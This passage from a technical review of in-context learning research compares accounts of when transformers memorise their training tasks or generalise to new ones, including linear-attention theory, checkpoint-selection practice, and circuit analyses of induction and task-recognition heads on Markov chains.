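Wurgaft and colleagues built a model that predicts the timing. In each of three settings (urns, regression and classification), they trained transformers on pools of different sizes, saved checkpoints, and computed the relative distance d_rel, which runs from 0 for a generaliser to 1 for a memoriser.

Plotting d_rel against pool size and training steps gives a map with a memorising region and a generalising region. After any fixed number of steps, networks trained on small pools memorise, while those trained on large pools generalise. With an intermediate pool, a network first generalises and then memorises as training continues, which is called transient generalisation. Reducing the pool size and training for longer can therefore both move a network across the same boundary on the map.

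The model treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two ideal predictors' outputs. The weight on the memorising predictor is

1/(1 + e^(−η)),

where η is the log odds in its favour. When η is 0 the two predictors count equally, and when η is 2 the memorising predictor has a weight of 0.88.

In the formula given earlier, the log odds are the loss term γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL minus a complexity term. The exponent on N, the number of training steps, comes from assuming that a network's loss tends to fall as a power of training time, exceeding its final value by A/N^α after N steps. The total excess over those N steps grows as N^(1−α). If α were 0.5, four times as many steps would provide only twice as much evidence.

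The complexity term, which depends on the predictors' compressed sizes, does not change during training. The researchers try several compression programs and use the smallest size. The exponent β allows for the difference between a short program and one that a transformer can easily carry out.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows with every step, and once it exceeds the complexity term, the network mostly memorises.

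For each map, the researchers fit α, β and γ to the outputs of some checkpoints and predict the outputs of the rest, without access to the networks' weights. Besides the close match for regression reported earlier, the model's predictions agreed with the networks' at an average rate of 0.92 in classification, and the rank correlation for urns was 0.97. The model's weight on the memorising predictor also correlated with d_rel at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings, although the researchers had not fitted it to d_rel. The model uses three fitted numbers per map, whereas fitting a separate weight at every point would have taken more than 900 for many of the maps.

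These figures describe predictions on sequences from seen tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues leave held-out tasks to future work, so the model cannot replace a held-out test.

### The time before memorisation

The two predictors have equal weight when η = 0. Solving for the number of steps gives

N* = [complexity term/(γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

A larger pool raises the complexity term and lowers ΔL, the memorising predictor's advantage in loss. Both changes make N* longer, and the effect is more than proportional because the exponent is greater than 1. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would make N* four times as long. If ΔL also fell by 10%, N* would be almost five times its original length.

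The formula does not guarantee that N* grows faster than the pool. If the size of the memorising predictor is proportional to the number of tasks M, the complexity term grows roughly as M^β and, ignoring any change in ΔL, N* grows roughly as M^(β/(1−α)). If β is small, N* could grow more slowly than M. In the urn experiments, N* did grow faster than M, as the fitted model predicted, though the last two networks to cross the boundary crossed later than predicted.

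Raventós and colleagues' early-stopping time grew only as about the square root of pool size. This is the step at which a network is closest to ridge and begins to drift away from it. The network is halfway to memorising at N*, and the gap between the two times can become much longer with larger pools.

For any finite pool, the memorising predictor has a lower loss than the generalising one, so the formula always gives a finite N*. But the difference can be so small that no practical training run would reach N*. In work on Markov chains, described in a later section, generalisation instead persists above a certain pool size.

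### Transient generalisation without learned features

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* explains the same pattern with much simpler models. A *kernel* model measures how similar a new input is to every training input and combines the training answers based on those similarities. Its features and similarity measure stay fixed during training, whereas a transformer learns its own features and can build specialised circuits from them.

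On the regression problem, a kernel model learns simple functions of the context before complicated ones. As the number of training sequences grows, it passes through three phases:

1. It learns the average of the pool vectors and uses this average whatever the context.
2. It learns to multiply each context input by its answer and add up the results. This sum points roughly towards the true regression vector, so the model can handle new tasks.
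3. It learns products of more terms, which pull its estimate towards the nearest stored vector.

A normal distribution is completely described by its mean and covariance, and the model needs only these to reach the second phase. A finite sample also has accidental features, such as *skewness* (lopsidedness) and *kurtosis* (how heavy its tails are), which distinguish the pool from the family and which the memorising predictor uses. The generalising solution is therefore approximately the memorising solution without its more complicated terms, and a model generalises because it has not yet finished fitting the pool.

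Networks with fixed random features followed this pattern. Their error on new tasks fell below dMMSE's after roughly 100,000 to a million training sequences and began to rise again after about 10 million.

The second phase only approximates ridge regression. Its main term captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the ridge solution, where L is the number of examples and d is the dimension. With 15 examples in eight dimensions, the fraction is 15/24, or 62.5%, so such a model can reach its best performance on new tasks and still fall well short of the ideal.

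The paper also trained 12-layer transformers on three pools of 256 tasks, each adjusted to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. One pool was an ordinary random draw. The other two were symmetric, which removes skewness, and had their kurtosis reduced to 30% of its original value in one and to zero in the other. The network trained on the ordinary pool memorised first, and the one trained on the 30% pool memorised later. The network trained on the zero-kurtosis pool generalised until the end of training.

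This shows that pool size alone does not determine when a network memorises. Comparisons with the ordinary pool change both skewness and kurtosis, so only the comparison between the two symmetric pools isolates kurtosis. The paper tested only one pool size, which is not enough to support its claim that the number of tasks does not matter in itself.

### Does this compete with the complexity account?

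The kernel account supports the general idea in Carroll et al. and Wurgaft et al. that simple solutions come first and more accurate ones later. It also makes "simple" more specific: in regression, a simple solution uses only low-order statistics of the pool.

The two accounts differ on how the change happens. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a shift of weight between two separate predictors, while *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* describes one function that becomes steadily more detailed. The symmetric pools are a difficult case for the two-predictor model. Every vector in a symmetric pool has a mirror image, so an ideal compression program would have to store only half of the vectors. If compressed size determined the timing and the advantage in loss stayed the same, networks with symmetric pools should memorise sooner, but they memorised later. This casts doubt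 on the two-predictor model but doesn't refute it, because nobody appears to have fitted the model to these pools. The LLC might still be consistent with the later memorisation, since it measures how hard a solution is for a particular network, regardless of how long the solution would be as a program.

The kernel theory also covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and its exact predictions apply only to models that cannot learn features. It proves that transient generalisation does not require competing circuits, but transformers may still have them. In the Omniglot experiments, weight decay on the attention layers alone did not stop the decline, while weight decay on the feed-forward layers reduced it. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that stored labels and copying compete inside the network.

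### How often to test

Error on new tasks can reach its lowest point very early in training. In Carroll and colleagues' 150,000-step runs, it did so after 2,570 steps with a pool of 16 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128. Testing every 10,000 steps would have missed the lowest point for every pool of up to 64 tasks.

They saved 2,203 checkpoints per run, some every 100 steps and the rest at intervals that grew in proportion to the time elapsed. Most studies can manage with fewer. If each test comes 20% later than the one before, about 66 tests cover 150,000 steps, but the last gap is 25,000 steps. Adding a test every 5,000 steps fills the late gaps and keeps the total below 100.

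Using the same validation tasks and sequences in every test makes the curve smoother, because changes in the score then come from the network and not from new test data. Each test should also record the score on seen tasks. Training for long enough is just as important, as the Omniglot runs that stopped at 500,000 steps show.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers also use the split between validation and test tasks for checkpoints. They choose one checkpoint by its score on the validation tasks and run the final test only on that one.

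Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60% and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 65% on average, by luck. On fresh test tasks, the chosen checkpoint would average 60%. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints make similar errors on the same tasks, which reduces this bias without removing it. Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints before choosing also helps. Carroll and colleagues smooth their curves before they locate the minimum, using the same 512 sequences that they plot. That is adequate for studying when the minimum occurs, but the value at the minimum would slightly overstate performance.

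Letting the run continue and going back to a saved checkpoint is safer than stopping as soon as the validation score gets worse, because the score can also get slightly worse on a loss plateau, before the network has learned anything useful. The rule for choosing a checkpoint should be fixed in advance and applied separately to each run, because the best step varies with the pool and the starting weights. If the network also has to do well on seen tasks, the rule has to include the scores on both new and seen tasks, since the best checkpoint for new tasks is usually not the best for the pool.

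### Ruling out a learning-rate effect

A learning rate that is too high can also make a network worse at new tasks, but it usually makes the network worse at seen tasks too. In transient generalisation, the error on seen tasks keeps falling while the error on new tasks rises, and the network's predictions move towards those of the memorising predictor.

The learning rate is unlikely to explain why the ability faded in the Omniglot experiments, because the updates were getting smaller as it faded. The rate peaked after 4,000 steps and then fell with the inverse square root of the step count, to about 9% of its peak at 500,000 steps and 0.9% at 50 million.

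The regression runs are harder to interpret because their learning rate rose steadily for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. For all pools of up to 724 tasks, the lowest error on new tasks came during the rise. But Carroll and colleagues also trained a network on unlimited tasks, with the same schedule and starting weights, and its error on new tasks was lowest at the end of training. The rising rate alone therefore did not cause the loss of generalisation.

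When the pool grew from 16 to 128 tasks, the step with the lowest error came 5.7 times later, at step 14,700 instead of 2,570. This is less than the eightfold increase in pool size, but early steps had a much lower learning rate. If each step is weighted by its learning rate, the training up to these two points equals about 2,160 and 66 steps at the full rate, a 33-fold increase. Whether the time grows more slowly or faster than the pool therefore depends on how one counts steps, so a study that reports such a trend should also report the learning-rate schedule.

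A direct check is to restart training from the best checkpoint at several constant learning rates. If the error on new tasks rises only at the highest rate, along with the error on seen tasks, the learning rate is the likely cause. If the network drifts towards the memorising predictor at every rate, but more slowly at the lower ones, the generalisation was transient. The same check works for a network that seems to have stopped changing because its learning rate fell almost to zero.

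## Estimating how many training tasks are needed

A sweep over pool sizes takes a lot of compute because each size requires training a separate network. A formula that gave the required number of tasks in advance would avoid most of this training. Researchers have derived such formulas for networks simple enough to solve exactly, most of which use linear attention.

### Attention without the softmax

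An ordinary attention head turns its scores into weights with the *softmax*, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. *Linear attention* uses the raw scores as weights instead. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) analyses a single linear attention layer, without an MLP, on the regression problem.

Each example enters the layer as a column containing xᵢ and yᵢ, and the query enters as x with a zero in place of the unknown answer. The layer multiplies each example's value by its score and adds up the results. The useful part of the value is a multiple of yᵢ, and the useful part of the score is xᵢᵀAx, where A is a learned matrix. The prediction therefore reduces to

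ŷ = x·(Γs), where s = (1/L) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Here L is the number of examples, and Γ is a d-by-d matrix that combines the relevant weights. The layer compresses the context into the d numbers in s and applies the same matrix to them for every task. If the inputs have independent entries with variance 1, s equals w plus sampling error, so a Γ close to the identity matrix recovers the task. Lu and colleagues also give the layer the average squared answer. This average is nearly constant in high dimensions and lets the layer add a fixed vector to its estimate. The examples below omit this term.

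Because the prediction is linear in Γ, training the layer is itself a regression problem with the entries of Γ as unknowns, and it has an exact solution. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, derive the best Γ for unlimited tasks. For the inputs and tasks of the running example, it is the identity matrix multiplied by

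L/(L + d + 1 + σ²).

With 15 examples in eight dimensions, this factor is 0.62. The layer's expected squared error on a new task is then about 3.3, compared with a little over 0.5 for ridge regression and 8.25 for always answering zero. Wu and colleagues prove that the best layer comes close to ridge regression when the signal is not much stronger than the noise, but in the running example the signal has a variance of 8 and the noise 0.25. The layer therefore remains far from the ideal generaliser even when it is trained on enough tasks.

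### One task per dimension

Lu and colleagues let the dimension grow without limit while keeping three ratios fixed:

- α = L/d, the number of examples per dimension;
- κ = M/d, the number of tasks per dimension;
- τ = n/d², where n is the number of training sequences.

The number of examples needed to estimate the d entries of w is proportional to d, and so is the number of tasks needed to estimate how tasks vary in d dimensions. The number of sequences has to grow with d² because Γ has about d² entries. When d is large and these quantities grow at these rates, random fluctuations average out, which gives formulas for the errors on seen and held-out tasks. Some steps in the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations in about 100 dimensions agree with the results.

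To measure generalisation, the researchers subtract the error on seen tasks from the error on held-out tasks. The result is zero for ridge regression, which does not use the pool. For linear attention with very long contexts and very many training sequences, the gap is

(1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1, and 0 if κ > 1,

where ρ is the noise variance on a scale where the signal has variance 1. The paper defines c as τ/α, but its full formula for the error gives α/τ. Only the second version fits another of its results: with too few tasks and a fixed number of sequences per d², the held-out error of a layer without regularisation grows without limit as contexts get longer.

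Without noise, the gap is 1 − κ, which we can derive directly. With a very long context, s equals w, so training requires Γw = w for every vector in the pool. Because Γ is linear, it is then also correct for all linear combinations of those vectors. If M is below d, the M random vectors span M directions, and a small penalty on the weights keeps Γ at zero in the remaining directions. For a new task, the layer therefore recovers the part of w inside the span and loses the rest.

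In eight dimensions, each missing direction adds 1 to the expected squared error, on top of the noise variance of 0.25:

| Tasks in the pool (M) | κ | Error on seen tasks | Error on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 7.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Eight random vectors span the whole space, so a ninth adds no new direction.

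With shorter contexts the transition is gradual, and for large pools the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. In the running example, with 15 examples in the context and unlimited training sequences, the gap is roughly 10/M, or 0.16 for a pool of 64 tasks. The error is still above 3 on both kinds of task, so a small gap does not mean the layer predicts well.

The gap for dMMSE falls much more slowly, because dMMSE needs a stored vector near every new task, and the number of training tasks this requires grows exponentially with the dimension.

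### Why trained transformers needed thousands of tasks

The base network of Raventós and colleagues reached its threshold at 16,384 to 32,768 tasks in eight dimensions, or about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks per dimension. The formula gives one task per dimension.

An important reason is that linear attention cannot express the memorising predictor. The layer's estimate Γs is always a linear function of s, whereas dMMSE weights the stored vectors by exponentials of their errors. For the earlier pool of two slopes, +1 and −1, with noise variance 0.25, the memorising predictor's estimate works out as

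ŵ = tanh(Σ xᵢyᵢ / 0.25),

an S-shaped curve that levels off at the stored slopes. Linear attention can only multiply Σ xᵢyᵢ by a constant. After four examples with x = 1 and y = 0.3, the best linear attention layer for contexts of that length estimates 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.19, compared with 1.00 for the memorising predictor and 0.28 for ridge regression.

The layer's expected training loss depends on the two slopes only through their mean square, which is 1, the same as for a standard normal distribution. Training on just these two slopes therefore produces the same layer as training on the whole family. In the kernel model described earlier, higher-order terms pull the estimate towards a stored vector late in training. Linear attention lacks those terms, so the layer cannot snap to a stored slope on held-out tasks.

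At κ = 1, the pool covers every direction in which tasks vary, whereas the threshold for softmax transformers is the point at which a network that can store small pools stops moving towards the memorising predictor as it trains on more sequences. Covering eight directions does not prevent such a network from memorising, since the base network closely followed dMMSE with 64 tasks.

The formulas also leave out the MLP blocks. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), which studies a different task with linear attention, describes the MLP as the main site of memorisation in the full architecture, where it can act as a lookup table.

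The missing softmax alone does not explain the difference. Lu and colleagues also trained networks with two blocks of softmax attention and MLPs, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. When they plotted the gap against κ, the three curves roughly coincided. The gap approached zero below κ = 1, so these networks could generalise from fewer tasks than there were dimensions.

However, the networks were small, with layers only one unit wider than the input dimension, and they trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 10d² sequences. This is 4,000 sequences in 20 dimensions and 64,000 in 80, whereas each network in the regression sweep trained on at least 128 million new sequences. A small network with so little data may never learn to recognise individual tasks, but testing this would require training the same network both ways. The measurements also differ, because Lu and colleagues measure the size of the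 gap after training, not the effect of further training.

### One sequence per task

In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, every task supplies a single training sequence. The number of tasks is then also the number of sequences. They prove an upper bound on how far the trained layer's error exceeds that of the best possible Γ. When all input directions have equal variance, the bound is proportional to

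d²/M,

ignoring logarithmic factors. This is a weaker guarantee than one task per dimension might suggest, because each sequence provides only one equation for the roughly d² entries of Γ. With a reused pool, the two requirements separate: the number of tasks has to grow with d and the number of sequences with d².

Wu and colleagues describe the required number of tasks as independent of dimension, but this holds only when most of the input variance lies in a few directions. If each direction has half the variance of the one before, the bound is proportional to (L² + log² M)/M, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the dimension. This is consistent with their simulations, in which raising the dimension from 10 to 100 hardly changed the error when there were 100,000 tasks and the variances fell quickly.

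They also trained a three-layer transformer in 20 dimensions, and its error approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. But the variance along the ith direction was proportional to 1/i⁴, so the first direction accounted for 92% of the total. This result is weak evidence about a family like the running example, where all eight directions matter equally.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* also gives every training sequence its own task and follows Γ throughout training. The equations split into separate directions in the space of weights. Starting from zero, the weight in each direction covers a fraction

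1 − e^(−λt)

of the distance to its final value by time t, where λ measures how strongly the training data constrain that direction. Directions with small λ therefore take a long time to learn. Without weight decay, a training set of M sequences with M < d² leaves d² − M directions with λ = 0, and the data never determine the weights there.

As an indicator of memorisation, the paper proposes the *relative generalisation gap*,

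(test error − training error)/training error,

with a value of 5 as a rough boundary between memorising and generalising. Without weight decay, the gap drops below this boundary only after M = d², or 100 sequences in ten dimensions. The training error here comes from the training sequences themselves, so a large gap can mean that the layer has fitted individual answers. It measures a shortage of sequences as much as a shortage of tasks, and it cannot replace a comparison between new sequences from seen tasks and new sequences from held-out tasks. The ratio also hides the size of the errors: test and training errors of 0.6 and 0.1 give the same value as 0.006 and 0.001.

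### Which dimension to count

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* shows why knowing M and d may not be enough to calculate the ratio κ correctly. In its tasks, the inputs have 32 dimensions, and the answer is a nonlinear function of one weighted sum of the inputs. Each task has its own weights.

The *feature learner* applies linear attention to the 32 inputs, then a learned nonlinear function to the result. The *kernel learner* expands every input into 559 fixed features, which cover all linear and quadratic terms, then applies linear attention. In the theory, the relevant dimension is 32 for the feature learner and 559 for the kernel learner, so a pool of 24 tasks gives κ = 0.75 and κ = 0.04 respectively.

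After 1.2 million training sequences from the same 24 tasks, the errors were as follows, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1:

| Model | Seen tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |

The kernel learner is slightly better on the pool but much worse on held-out tasks. With unlimited sequences, the theory predicts held-out errors of 0.357 and 0.671, almost the same as the measured values, so only more tasks could reduce them substantially. The measured errors come from one training run, and the theory uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is well established but not rigorous. The predictions and measurements agree closely in most of the conditions tested.

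The dimension that determines the required pool size therefore depends on both the task family and the features the model uses to represent the tasks. For a deep transformer, these features are usually unknown and change during training, so it is unclear which dimension to put into the formula.

### Which scalings carry over

The linear growth with dimension seems to carry over. Raventós and colleagues measured thresholds in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and all three come to about 2,048 tasks per dimension, although each is known only to within a factor of two.

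The constant does not carry over from one network to another. In eight dimensions, the small network's threshold was about eight times lower than the base network's on the same tasks. A formula that contains only M and d cannot explain this difference or the effect of weight decay. Learning speed and capacity also impose limits, as shown by the experiments inside the network covered in the next section. One task per dimension is not a strict minimum either, since the softmax networks of Lu and colleagues closed the gap with fewer.

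The number of sequences also scales with d² when training on a fixed dataset. In unregularised linear attention, the error peaks sharply when n is about d², where the layer has just enough weights to fit every training answer. Lu and colleagues found the same kind of peak in softmax networks, where the number of sequences at the peak grew as d to a power between 1.7 and 2.1. They do not expect this peak when training uses new sequences at every step, as the regression sweep does.

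For uneven inputs, the result of Wu and colleagues also suggests counting only the directions that noticeably affect the answer, rather than all the input variables. All of these estimates assume that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the pool.

### Using a pilot sweep instead of a formula

Since the constant depends on the network and its training, researchers have to measure it. A pilot sweep does this on a smaller problem:

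1. Keep the architecture, network size, optimiser and weight decay planned for the final experiment, and reduce the dimension of the tasks.
2. Run the sweep of pool sizes described earlier, starting from about one task per dimension.
3. Locate the threshold from the crossing of the curves for two training lengths, and check that the held-out error is low enough there.
4. Repeat the sweep in at least two other dimensions, and extrapolate by no more than one or two doublings.

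Extrapolating from the thresholds as reported by Raventós and colleagues gives 2¹⁷ tasks, or about 131,000, in 64 dimensions, but this estimate is uncertain. If each threshold could lie anywhere between the reported pool size and its double, the estimate ranges from about 93,000 to 371,000. A pool of 2¹⁹ tasks would cover the whole range. In simulations, generating the extra tasks takes very little effort, but larger pools can prolong the loss plateau, so the final run may need more steps.

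Tasks may instead be scarce, for example when each one is a patient. Researchers can then set aside the held-out tasks and train on random subsets of an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the rest, using the same number of training steps each time. If the held-out error is still clearly lower with all of the training tasks than with half of them, collecting more tasks will probably help. If it has levelled off, the remaining error may come from the network, the context length or the training time. Training on more sequences from the same tasks can test whether training time is the cause. This method needs no formula for the ideal generaliser, but small subsets vary a great deal, so each size needs several random draws.

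## Checking the mechanism inside the network

Testing a range of pool sizes can show where networks stop memorising, but rarely why they stop there. A network may lack the capacity to store a larger pool, or it may learn to solve new tasks before it has had time to memorise the training tasks. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains before it generalised. This fits both explanations, because a wider network can store more chains and may also learn them faster. To separate capacity from speed, researchers have to find the parts of the network that memorise and the parts that generalise, and then interfere with them.

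### Four strategies for Markov chains

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on pools of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains with ten states each. A network can count single states or transitions between states, and it can forecast directly from these counts or use them to pick out a stored chain. Two tests distinguish these four strategies without an ideal predictor.

The first test shuffles the context, which keeps the frequency of each state but destroys the transitions. If the forecasts get much worse, the network was using the order of the states.

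For the second test, the researchers feed the network sequences from a new chain and read off the transition table that its forecasts imply. They measure the KL divergence to this table from the nearest chain in the training pool, and from the nearest chain in a fresh pool of the same size. The score is

1 − (divergence from the nearest training chain)/(divergence from the nearest fresh chain).

If the two divergences are 0.2 and 0.5, the score is 0.6. A network that does not use stored chains should be about equally far from both pools and score close to 0. The fresh pool is necessary because a large pool will contain a fairly similar chain by chance.

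Networks trained on small pools retrieved stored chains, and networks trained on large pools forecast from the counts. Networks trained on medium pools first retrieved chains, then switched to counting transitions, and then slowly returned to retrieving. The researchers also fitted each network's forecasts as a weighted average of the four strategies, using only sequences from seen chains. The fitted weights predicted how the error on new chains would fall and rise during training, although the error on seen chains fell smoothly throughout.

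These results also qualify the finding by Kirsch and colleagues that only sufficiently large networks generalise. Park and colleagues reproduced that finding when every network trained for the same number of steps. When they instead gave every network the same amount of computation, so that small networks trained for more steps, the small networks generalised from fewer chains than the large ones.

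### Looking for stored chains in the weights

If a network has memorised its chains, their transition probabilities should be somewhere in its weights. Park and colleagues looked for them in the last MLP. Each neuron there adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Passing this vector through the output layer on its own gives a probability for each next state, which the researchers compared with rows of the transition tables. For each of 100 rows, they chose the neuron with the closest match. The table gives the average KL divergence:

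| Chains in the pool | Rows from training chains | Rows from new chains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The last column is a better baseline than the untrained network's score of 0.34, because the best match among 256 neurons will often be fairly close by chance. The network trained on 4 chains has clearly stored them. With 64 chains, the difference is only 0.02, which is weak evidence by itself. The method also misses chains that a network stores across many neurons, and Park and colleagues found signs of this as the pool grew.

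Attention patterns changed along with behaviour. In a network with 64 chains, both layers initially spread their attention over the context. After 855 steps, when the network was generalising, the first layer attended to the previous state and the second to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. By step 110,133 the network was memorising again, and the second layer had gone back to spreading its attention evenly.

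Park and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A pattern that appears together with a behaviour may not cause it, and they left causal tests to later work.

### Two circuits that learn at different speeds

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argue that differences in learning speed govern this transition. They use a simplified version of the Omniglot problem. Before training, they draw M items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each sequence shows 100 labelled items and then a query that matches one of them. As with Omniglot, the network can either copy the label from the sequence or recall it from its weights. M counts item-label pairs, not tasks in the strict sense.

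The network has one attention layer followed by an MLP. When trained on far fewer than about 10,000 pairs, it learned to recall labels but failed on new items. When trained on far more, it copied labels for new items but could not recall the old ones. Near 10,000 pairs, some runs memorised and others generalised, and few fell in between.

To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy assume that the MLP only recalls, the attention layer only copies, and the network adds their outputs:

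probability of label +1 = σ(z_MLP + z_Att), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

They reduce the attention layer to two learned numbers. β sets how strongly it favours items that resemble the query, and w sets how much the copied label counts. Early in training, these numbers change at the rates

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β,

where N is the number of examples in the context, and c₁ and c₂ depend on what the MLP has memorised so far. c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 0.5, when the MLP is guessing. Once the MLP has memorised well enough to bring c₁ down to 0.01, the common factor c₁/N is 50 times smaller, and the attention layer learns far more slowly.

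Until copying works, the attention layer hardly affects the loss, so it has almost no influence on how fast the MLP memorises, although the MLP does influence how the attention layer learns. The network therefore generalises only if the attention layer learns to copy before the MLP has memorised nearly everything. The time the attention layer takes to learn copying is exponentially sensitive to the starting weights, which explains why runs near the threshold split into two groups.

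A larger set of pairs takes longer to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy call this relation a *memorisation scaling law* and use it to derive how the threshold grows with context length. In a simplified version of their argument, the attention layer's learning rate is proportional to 1/N, where N is the context length, so learning to copy takes time proportional to N if the MLP has memorised little. If memorising M pairs takes time proportional to M^ν, the two times match when M is proportional to N^(1/ν). With ν = 0.5, doubling the context length would raise the threshold fourfold.

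Capacity could still matter under these equations. If the MLP is too small to memorise every pair, c₁ never reaches zero and the attention layer eventually learns to copy, even if slowly. Nguyen and Reddy therefore say that the architecture determines whether speed or capacity sets the threshold.

Their account also covers the later decline in generalisation. In their one-layer network, copying faded when they penalised large weights more heavily in the attention layer than in the MLP. Once the MLP has memorised the labels, copying barely reduces the training loss, so the penalty can shrink the attention weights. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that weight decay on the feed-forward layers reduced the decline.

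The separation is unusually clean because recall in this problem needs only the query. With Markov chains, however, a network has to read the whole context to identify the chain, so memorising needs attention too.

### Four phases in a two-layer transformer

Gibson and colleagues traced how a transformer memorises and generalises on Markov chains. Their network has two layers of width 64, each with one attention block and one MLP. They trained it on sequences of 256 states for up to a million steps, with pools of 8 to 1,024 chains.

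Every network first learned to forecast from the frequencies of single states. Networks trained on a small pool next used those frequencies to identify a stored chain, then gradually came to use transitions to identify it. Networks trained on a large pool jumped from using frequencies to counting transitions, which works on any chain. Networks trained on intermediate pools made the same jump but later went back to retrieving stored chains.

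The researchers measured how much attention the first layer gives to the previous state, and how much the second layer gives to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. They also computed the effective number of positions that each layer attends to, e^H, where H is the entropy of the attention weights. Even attention over 256 positions gives 256, and attention split equally between two positions gives 2. The four phases look like this:

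| Phase | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from state frequencies | Spread over the context | Not needed |
| Retrieves a chain using state frequencies | Spread over the context | Minor role |
| Forecasts from transitions | Previous state | States that followed the current state before |
| Retrieves a chain using transitions | Previous state | Spread over the context |

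The first two phases have similar attention patterns and, with large pools, similar forecasts. Cutting connections inside the network distinguishes them, because a network that forecasts from frequencies does not use the current state, while one that retrieves a chain uses it to choose the right row of the table.

### The induction head

The circuit that predicts from transitions is an *induction head*, a pair of attention layers that researchers first identified in language models. Suppose the context is 4, 7, 2, 4, 7, 5, 4, 2, 4, and the network must predict what follows the final 4.

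1. The first attention layer copies the previous state into each position's residual stream, separately from the position's own state. The second position now holds a 7 together with the information that a 4 came before it.
2. At the last position, the second attention layer compares the current state, 4, with these copied states. It finds matches at the second, fifth and eighth positions.
3. It averages the states at those positions, which are 7, 7 and 2. The result gives 7 a share of two thirds and 2 a share of one third.
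4. The last MLP turns these shares into the network's forecast.

The ideal generaliser adds its pseudo-counts and gives state 7 a probability of 3/13 and state 2 a probability of 2/13. The pseudo-counts matter less in longer sequences. No step refers to a stored chain, so the procedure works equally well on new chains. In the trained network, the first MLP also processes each pair of states before the second attention layer compares them, although an induction head can work without this processing.

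The circuit is useful only when the first attention layer copies the previous state and the second searches those copies for matches, so neither change helps alone. This explains why the loss stays flat for a long time before it drops. Gibson and colleagues studied the drop in a simplified network without MLPs and found that two weak statistical regularities in the chains start the process. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. For ten-state chains drawn from this family, the probability of returning averages 10.8% instead of 10%.

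They tested this by redrawing the second-to-last state of every sequence, which removes that regularity. As their theory predicted, attention to the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The theory also predicts how the time to form an induction head depends on sequence length, but this prediction failed for networks that encode positions the same way as the main network. The theory therefore explains well why the circuit forms suddenly, but is less reliable for predicting when it forms.

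Above the lower of the two thresholds discussed below, the induction head forms at the same time regardless of the number of chains. Memorisation takes longer as the pool grows.

### The task recognition head

The memorising network uses the same two layers differently. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a *task recognition head* and describe it with two equations:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) and forecast = ψ(sₙ, φ),

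where sᵢ is the state at position i and n is the length of the context.

1. *Encoding.* The first attention layer and the first MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ.
2. *Pooling.* The second attention layer averages these vectors over the context. The average, φ, is the *task vector*.
3. *Decoding.* The second MLP, written ψ, combines the task vector with the current state and produces the stored chain's probabilities for the next state.

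The encoding has to be nonlinear. For example, a two-state chain that switches state 90% of the time and one that stays put 90% of the time both spend half their time in each state. If λ were only a code for the first state plus a code for the second, its average would depend only on how often each state occurs, and the two chains would have the same task vector. The first MLP can give each pair of states its own code, which makes the averages differ.

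To tell M equally likely chains apart, a task vector must carry log₂M bits of information about which chain produced the context, or 6 bits for 64 chains. During training, the measured information rose towards log₂M, and the task vectors of different chains separated into clusters.

### Cutting connections

*Ablation* removes part of a network and measures how the network's output changes. Gibson and colleagues divided their transformer into 23 connections between blocks. They cut one connection at a time by replacing the vector it carries with that vector's average over 512 sequences. This removes information specific to the current sequence while keeping what is common to all of them. They measured the KL divergence between the original forecasts and the new ones.

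The researchers first drafted each circuit from the connections whose removal had a large effect. Cutting one connection at a time can mislead, because another connection may carry the same information. They therefore cut all the connections outside the draft at once and checked whether the network still gave similar forecasts. They also tried adding and removing individual connections, and found, for example, that the draft of the induction head contained one unnecessary connection and lacked a useful one.

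The memorising circuits were traced in networks trained on 32 chains, and the generalising circuits in networks trained on 1,024. Networks trained on 64 and 128 chains performed poorly when restricted to the memorising circuit, and adding single connections helped only a little. The 128-chain network is important because it generalised before it memorised. Its memorising circuit seems to use the same three steps, but with extra connections that the simple diagram leaves out.

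### Swapping the task vector

*Patching* replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. Gibson and colleagues ran a sequence from chain A through a network and saved the output of the second attention layer, which contains the task vector. They then ran a sequence from chain B and replaced that layer's output with the saved one.

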